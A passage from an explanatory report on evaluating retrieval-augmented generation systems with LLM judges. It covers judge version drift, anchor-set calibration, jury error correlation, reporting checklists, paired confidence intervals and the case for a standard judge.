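2. If tau between the old and new judges is lower than both judges' tau with themselves, rescore the old material with the new judge or keep the old judge.
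3. If more than 10% of anchors pass with one judge and fail with the other, calibrate by fitting a conversion formula to the anchor scores.

The order matters because a conversion formula can make the averages match even when the new judge has lost its resolution.

As written, the rescoring rule is too sensitive. In the three open-model pairs and a test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, tau was always lower between versions than within either version. For GPT, it was 0.85 between versions, and 0.89 and 0.92 within them. The rule would therefore require rescoring in all four cases, yet Zhang and Yang recommend calibration for GPT. Their trials of the procedure applied only the withholding and calibration rules. A team could instead rescore only when tau drops by a minimum amount, chosen according to how much reordering the team can tolerate.

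The GPT test also shows that anchors can underestimate a change. GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 SDs on the anchors but by 0.73 SDs on 220 other proposals. The two versions gave different pass/fail results for 12.5% of the anchors and 33% of the other proposals. Calibration reduced the 33% to 19%. It couldn't change which proposals were in the top 30%, because the formula didn't change their order.

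About 24 anchors were enough when the new judge worked properly, provided they included both clean and flawed examples. For RAG, a comparable set would contain correct, incorrect and borderline answers from every system the team wants to compare. The old judge must score these answers before its provider retires it.

### Strictness depends on the version and the task

Essay scoring is further evidence that updates are unpredictable. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Relative to human scores, the judges ranged from 30 points too lenient to 189 points too strict. The table shows the results of five version changes. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

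| Replacement | Change in average score | Correlation with humans | Weighted kappa with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

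Two successive Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so a team couldn't have predicted the second change from the first. Checking only correlations would have missed both changes. After the second update, a school comparing this year's essays with last year's would have seen scores fall by 133 points even if its students wrote just as well.

A judge's strictness also depended on the essays and the rubric. Llama 3.3 70B was the only judge more lenient than humans on the Brazilian essays, but on four sets of English essays it scored below the human raters by an average of 19% of the range. When the rubric for the Brazilian essays asked for one overall grade instead of five separate ones, some judges became stricter and others more lenient, by as much as 0.79 SDs of the human scores. A conversion formula from one rubric or collection of texts may therefore be wrong for another.

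Correcting each judge's scores using 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point fall almost completely, leaving an average error of 0.1 points. The correction helped less with individual essays. Adding a constant to each judge's scores reduced the typical error across all judges from 191 points to 160, and a linear formula reduced it to 154. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed by the human score but were originally failed by Nova Lite. After the correction this fell to 10%, but Nova Lite also passed 16% that should have failed.

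Detecting a change takes fewer essays than correcting it and needs no human scores. Having both versions score the same 20 essays would detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. The 19-point Opus change needed about 100. For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, the standard approximation is

number of answers ≈ 7.8 × (s / d)²

where d is the change in the average score and s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two judges' scores for the same answer. If s is 0.30 on a scale of 0 to 1, a team needs about 70 answers to detect a change of 0.10 and about 280 to detect one of 0.05. The test can show that scores have moved, but it can't show which judge is right.

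Sunkavalli also checked for silent changes by sending the judges the same 12 essays at intervals. During the study, the provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4, which was easy to notice because all 12 requests failed at the next check. The study doesn't show how often providers change a model's behaviour without changing its name.

### Do these results apply to RAG answers?

Research proposals and essays have no reference answer, and assessing their quality leaves more room for opinion than checking a refund period. Changing the judge may therefore affect factual correctness scores less. The code-review test gives this some support, since finding a bug is closer to checking a fact, and Qwen's shift nearly disappeared on that test. But Mistral's shift was larger on code than on proposals.

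A reference answer might help by giving both judges the same information. Zhang and Yang tried something similar by adding identical facts about each proposal to the prompt, but this reduced the gap between versions by only 0.06 SDs, and irrelevant facts had at least as much effect. This is weak evidence about reference answers because the added facts covered only about 5% of the defects that human reviewers had found, whereas a reference answer contains the information the judge needs to check.

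When answers are graded only as correct or incorrect, switching to a stricter judge can reverse the order of two systems. Suppose 75% of system X's answers are clearly correct and 10% are borderline, while 60% of system Y's are clearly correct and 30% are borderline. A judge that accepts borderline answers gives X 85% and Y 90%. A stricter version that rejects them gives X 75% and Y 60%. Subtracting a constant from the old scores can't reproduce this result, because X loses 10 points and Y loses 30.

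*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports a test on 200 answers to technical-support questions from the NVIDIA data on RAG answers, each graded by humans on a three-level scale. The smallest Qwen3 judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, gave the same grade as the humans 59.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 52.6% to 66.1%), compared with 53.0% (46.1% to 59.8%) for the 32-billion-parameter version. The intervals overlap, so the result doesn't show that the smaller judge was better, but it also gives no sign that a much larger judge improved agreement on these answers.

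Disagreement among the human annotators may limit how closely any judge can match their grades. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.562 on these answers, while the best judge, GLM-5.1, had a kappa of 0.620 with them and matched their grade 68.0% of the time.

Larger judges were sometimes more accurate on other tasks. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately difficult comparisons between two answers, accuracy rose from 46.3% with the smallest Qwen3 judge to 67.8% with the largest. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, it changed from 77.9% to 76.9%. The paper also tested four successive releases of MiniMax and found no significant change in accuracy in any of its nine tests of an update.

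Judges with equal accuracy can make different mistakes, as GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B did in Godbole and Jia's study. The MiniMax results therefore don't show that a team could change judge versions halfway through a comparison.

The study of 54 judges on RAGAS Answer Accuracy also found mixed results for newer versions. GPT-4.1 agreed with the annotators more than GPT-4o did, but GPT-4.1 mini did no better than GPT-4o mini. That study and the technical-support test measured agreement with humans, but not how much a system's score changes with the judge. A team that needs to know the size of that change should run both judges on its own RAG answers.

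### Juries

A team could use several judges and take a majority vote, so that its results depend less on any one model. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right 94% of the time. But the same answers tend to be difficult for different judges, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of them make.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* measures this with an error correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when all votes on a question are right or wrong together. The model assumes that each question has its own probability of a correct vote. These probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters

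α = p × s and β = (1 − p) × s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

and p is the accuracy of a single vote. When ρ is high, most of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so asking again usually gives the same verdict. With p = 0.80 and ρ = 0.70, a jury of five is right about 81% of the time, barely better than one judge.

The measured correlations on LLMBar were of this size or higher. For juries made by asking the same model several times, ρ was 0.66 to 0.71 with MiniMax and 0.94 to 0.97 with Qwen3. Accuracy with the smallest Qwen3 model was 46.3% for one vote, 47.5% for three and 48.2% for five. The statistical model that accounts for correlated errors predicted jury accuracy to within 2 points, while the one that assumes independence was typically off by 8 or 9 points.

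Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. This is consistent with the TREC results, in which Llama 3.1 405B often judged support to be partial when GPT-4o did.

Letting judges debate produced larger changes. When the smallest Qwen3 model debated with GLM-5.1, accuracy on LLMBar rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. But when the code couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and it didn't log how often this happened, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from correcting these default votes. The same problem can affect a single replacement judge if it formats its verdicts differently from the old one.

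Averaging several judges' scores can still make a replacement less disruptive. If a version that scores 0.10 higher replaces one of five judges, the average rises by only 0.02. But if a provider updates several of the judges together and they all become more lenient, the average can rise by almost as much as a single judge's score would.

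## What a comparison should report

Many papers use a judge model without showing that it works. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation. In 2025, 46% of the papers used a judge model, up from less than 1% before 2023, but only 16% of all papers that year, or about a third of those with a judge, checked the judge against human evaluation. It is less clear how many papers leave out the judge's exact version, because these figures only cover validation.

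Evaluations in other languages have a similar problem. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) covers 33 papers, most of which relied on a single judge, and only one of which combined the verdicts of several.

Official guidance is recent and isn't specific to RAG. NIST, the US standards institute, released a draft guide in January 2026 and took comments until March 31 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026), which it wrote for outside evaluators of AI models. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU and Japan.

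### A combined list

The broadest checklist comes from Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*. Its 45 questions range from who will use the results to which version of the judge produced them. For a comparison of RAG systems, the published recommendations can be combined into 12 steps:

1. State what the score estimates. It could be factual correctness or faithfulness, and Fiedler asks authors to say whether it is raw or corrected for judge error. NIST's *New Report* also separates accuracy on a test's own questions from accuracy on all similar questions. The second is more uncertain, so two systems can differ significantly on the first but not on the second.
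2. Name the metric and its settings, and explain how the code calculates the final score. In the earlier Eiffel Tower example, the same answer scored 0.5, 0.67 or 1.0 depending on one RAGAS setting.
3. Give the framework's version. The International Network recommends recording the commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the code. A framework's name isn't enough, because an update can change its prompts or default judge.
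4. Give the judge's exact version, its provider and the date of use. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department, asks for the version, and Chehbouni and colleagues also ask for the date. The provider matters because two companies can run the same model differently, for example by rounding its internal numbers to save memory.
5. Publish the full prompt and scale. Readers can't assume a standard scale, since each of the five that Liu and colleagues tested worked best in at least one setting.
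6. List the decoding settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort, and say whether the code took the judge's most likely grade or an average. A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical results, partly because providers process requests in batches.
7. Count the verdicts that the code couldn't read, and say what it did with them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* asks for both. Suppose the code can't read 5% of verdicts and 80% of the rest are passes. The pass rate is 0.80 if the code skips the unreadable verdicts and 0.76 if it counts them as failures.
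8. Say how many times each system answered each question and how many times the judge scored each answer. If several judges voted, report how strongly their errors correlate, because judges that make the same mistakes add little information.
9. Describe the human-labelled sample, including its size, who labelled it, how the team chose the answers and how often the annotators agreed.
10. Give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J for each system, with confidence intervals. Fiedler also asks for the difference in J between systems, since unequal error rates can reverse a comparison.
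11. Give a confidence interval for the gap between systems that keeps their answers to the same question paired. Authors should also say which sources of chance it covers, such as the choice of questions, the human-labelled sample or repeated runs of the judge.
12. Keep the systems' answers and the judge's raw outputs. The International Network recommends storing both, and a team needs the answers to score them again with a new judge.

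### Where the recommendations differ

The three statistical recommendations address different problems. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a corrected score, with an interval that accounts for chance variation in both the test answers and the human labels. Fiedler also asks whether the correction is trustworthy. If J is low or differs between systems, he advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result. The audit trail in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* focuses on faults in the process, such as unreadable verdicts, a preference for padded answers and correlated votes.

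Lee et al. and Fiedler differ most on reusing human labels across systems. Lee et al. show that one set of judge error rates can be used for several systems if the judge's verdicts depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler wants authors to justify this assumption, and doing so requires at least some labels from every system. His advice is safer for RAG because systems can differ in style and in the kinds of mistakes they make.

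A team that follows only Fiedler's list could miss a simple software fault. If the labelled answers go through the same code as the test answers, unreadable verdicts become part of the judge's measured error rates. The correction can then partly compensate for them, but the team won't know whether the judge graded the answers wrongly or just formatted its verdicts badly, which may be easy to fix.

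The number of labels needed depends on the system's accuracy. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 0.1 wide. The judge has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, and it passes 30% of answers. The corrected accuracy is therefore (0.3 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0, and the interval is narrow partly because accuracy can't be negative. By their variance formula, if the same judge scored a system with an accuracy of 0.80, an interval 0.1 wide would require about 560 labels, split evenly between correct and incorrect answers, even with unlimited test answers.

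Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about 10 labels of each type, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest. In the 0.80 example, the best split puts about 72% of the labels on correct answers and reduces the total to about 470.

### Two systems, two metrics and two judges

Suppose a team has stored answers from systems X and Y to the same 400 questions. It scores them with a claim-counting metric (F1) and a whole-answer metric (pass rate), using two judges for each metric.

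| Metric | Judge | X | Y | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim F1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.66 | +0.05 |
| Claim F1 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.60 | +0.03 |
| Pass rate | 1 | 0.82 | 0.78 | +0.04 |
| Pass rate | 2 | 0.88 | 0.89 | −0.01 |

On these questions, X has the higher claim F1 with both judges, but its lead in pass rate depends on the judge. Neither judge is stricter overall, since Judge 2 gives both systems a lower F1 than Judge 1 does but a higher pass rate. Judge 2 might split answers into more claims, or penalize missing details less when it grades the whole answer. The team would have to read its outputs to find out.

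Scores in the table can't be compared across judges. If one team had published X's pass rate from Judge 1 (0.82) and another had published Y's from Judge 2 (0.89), Y would seem to be 7 points ahead. When the same judge scores both systems, Y is either 4 points behind or 1 point ahead, depending on the judge. X's F1 of 0.71 and its pass rate of 0.82 can't be compared either, because they measure different things.

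X leads in three of the four rows, but these aren't three independent pieces of evidence, since all the rows come from the same answers. Judge error could also explain the lead. If 80% of each system's answers are correct, Judge 1 would produce the whole four-point lead in pass rate if it passed X's correct answers just 5 percentage points more often than the other system's.

The eight scores aren't enough to calculate confidence intervals, which depend on the results for individual questions. Suppose that with Judge 1, only X passes on 32 questions and only Y passes on 16. The lead is (32 − 16) / 400 = 0.04, and an approximate 95% interval is

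(b − c) / n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

where b is 32, c is 16 and n is 400. This gives 0.01 to 0.07. If the team ignored the pairing and treated the answers as two separate samples, the interval would be −0.02 to 0.10, and X's lead would no longer be statistically significant.

With Judge 2, suppose only X passes on 18 questions and only Y passes on 22. The interval is then −0.04 to 0.02, so Y's one-point lead could easily be due to chance. For claim F1, suppose the difference between the systems' scores on the same question has a standard deviation of 0.25. The intervals are then 0.03 to 0.07 with Judge 1 and 0.01 to 0.05 with Judge 2. A careful author could write:

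> On the same 400 questions, X had a higher claim F1 than Y with both Judge 1 (difference 0.05, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.07) and Judge 2 (0.03, 0.01 to 0.05). X also had a higher pass rate with Judge 1 (0.04, 0.01 to 0.07), but not with Judge 2 (−0.01, −0.04 to 0.02). Without human labels, we cannot say which system is more often correct.

In a real paper, the author would give the judges' exact versions instead of "Judge 1" and "Judge 2". The author also shouldn't say that the judges disagree about which system is better, because Judge 2's interval includes a small lead for X. To test whether the judge affects the gap, the author would need an interval for the difference between the two gaps (0.05), calculated question by question.

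### Human labels from each domain

A judge that works well in one field may do badly in another. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 1,200 RAG answers, 100 from each of 12 datasets. Its AUROC for separating faithful answers from unfaithful ones ranged from 0.62 on legal contracts, not far above chance (0.5), to 0.88 on questions written by experts. With 100 answers per dataset, each figure could be off by about 0.1, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole range. The reference labels came from language models calibrated against human annotations, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

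A cheaper judge, GPT-4.1 nano, had an AUROC of only 0.60 on the same answers. All its verdicts were readable and its explanations were plausible, so the team could detect the problem only by comparing its scores with the labels.

Zeloni and colleagues therefore require a new set of human labels for every field where a client uses the system. They set a minimum of 30 cases for a rough check and 100 for a judge whose scores will affect a release decision. At least 30% of the cases must be correct and at least 30% incorrect, and some must be borderline. Two people label each case independently. The team must repeat the check if it changes the judge's version.

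Even 100 labels leave a lot of uncertainty. If 30 of the answers are incorrect and the judge rejects 24 of them, its specificity is 0.80, with a 95% interval of about 0.63 to 0.90. If only 10 are incorrect and it rejects 8, its specificity is still 0.80, but the interval widens to about 0.49 to 0.94. Samples this small are enough to identify a very poor judge, but not to confirm a gap of a few points between two systems.

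### Old scores without stored answers

Suppose a paper from last year reports a pass rate of 0.78 for system Y, but nobody kept the system's answers. A new team can't rescore them, and it can convert the old score with an anchor set only if the old judge is still available.

If the old judge is still available, the best option is usually to score the new system's answers with it, using the old questions, reference answers, prompt, settings and framework version. Both scores are then on the same scale. If the paper didn't publish results for each question, the team can't pair the results when calculating the interval for the difference. With scores of 0.82 and 0.78 on 400 questions, that interval would be −0.02 to 0.10, as in the unpaired calculation above. The comparison assumes that the judge still behaves as it did last year.

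If the old judge is gone but system Y still exists, the team can run Y again and score both systems with a current judge. The result is a new measurement of Y, since its answers or document collection may have changed. If both the judge and the system are gone, the team can cite the old score with its date and judge, but shouldn't rank it against new scores or calculate the difference between them.

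### A minimum version for small teams

A small company choosing between two versions of its help-desk assistant may not have time for 12 steps and hundreds of human labels. The International Network acknowledges that it is an open question which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize. ISED suggests basing the amount of disclosure on a system's risks and potential impact.

Most of the list is cheap, because the information already exists while the test is running. A reasonable minimum would be to:

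1. Score both systems' answers to the same questions with the same judge and settings.
2. Save the answers, the judge's raw outputs, the prompt and the exact software and model versions.
3. Report the number of unreadable verdicts and a paired interval for the gap.
4. Have a person label 30 random answers from each system without seeing the judge's verdicts.
5. Run a second judge on the same answers, or on a random part of them if cost is a problem.

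At two minutes per answer, the labelling takes two hours. If the team has more time, it can also read the answers to questions on which the judge passed only one system. In the example above, Judge 1's four-point lead for X comes entirely from 48 such questions. If the judge was wrong about many of them, the lead may not be real. But this check misses mistakes on questions where both systems got the same verdict, so it can't replace the random sample.

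*Reliability without Validity* proposes its own minimum protocol and warns against reporting only kappa, which measures how well the judge agrees with humans. Without checks for consistency and for the effect of swapping the order of answers, a good kappa can make a judge seem more reliable than it is. For a judge that grades one answer at a time, the consistency check can be as simple as scoring some of the answers twice.

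The minimum version can support a decision when one system is far ahead, but it is weak evidence about small differences. Zeloni and colleagues simulated release decisions for a new version that was truly 5 points worse than the old one. A simple rule was to release it unless its measured pass rate was more than 3 points lower. This rule led to release 41.8% of the time with 20 test cases and 29.3% of the time with 200. Their own rule, which used the estimated probability of a decline, reduced these figures to 33.0% and 22.2% but sent more good versions to human reviewers. A small team that finds a narrow lead should therefore call the result inconclusive or choose the cheaper system.

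### One standard judge for everyone

If every team used the same judge, prompt and framework, they would avoid the mistake of comparing systems using scores from different judges. The International Network also recommends using the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for all the systems in a comparison. The shared judge would have to be a downloadable model with fixed weights, because a provider can change or retire a hosted one.

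But a standard judge could still favour one system. Fiedler's judges put the wrong model ahead in biology even though each judge scored both models with the same prompt. Choosing a standard judge would also be difficult. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, GLM-5.1 was the most accurate judge on one set of answer comparisons, MiniMax-M2.7 on another and mimo-v2-pro on a third. A judge that did well on average might still be poor at checking legal contracts or answers in Finnish.

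With a standard judge, developers could also tune their systems to produce the style it scores highly, which would raise scores without making the answers more accurate. ISED warns that overly rigid standards can encourage this kind of gaming. NIST is also moving towards tests for particular uses. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft from August that helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

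A more practical compromise would be for each team to report scores from two judges. The team would choose its main judge by testing it on human-labelled answers from its own field, and the second would be a standard judge shared by all teams. Readers could compare the standard judge's scores across papers if the questions, reference answers and settings also matched. If the two judges favoured different systems, the team would know to collect more human labels before choosing a system.
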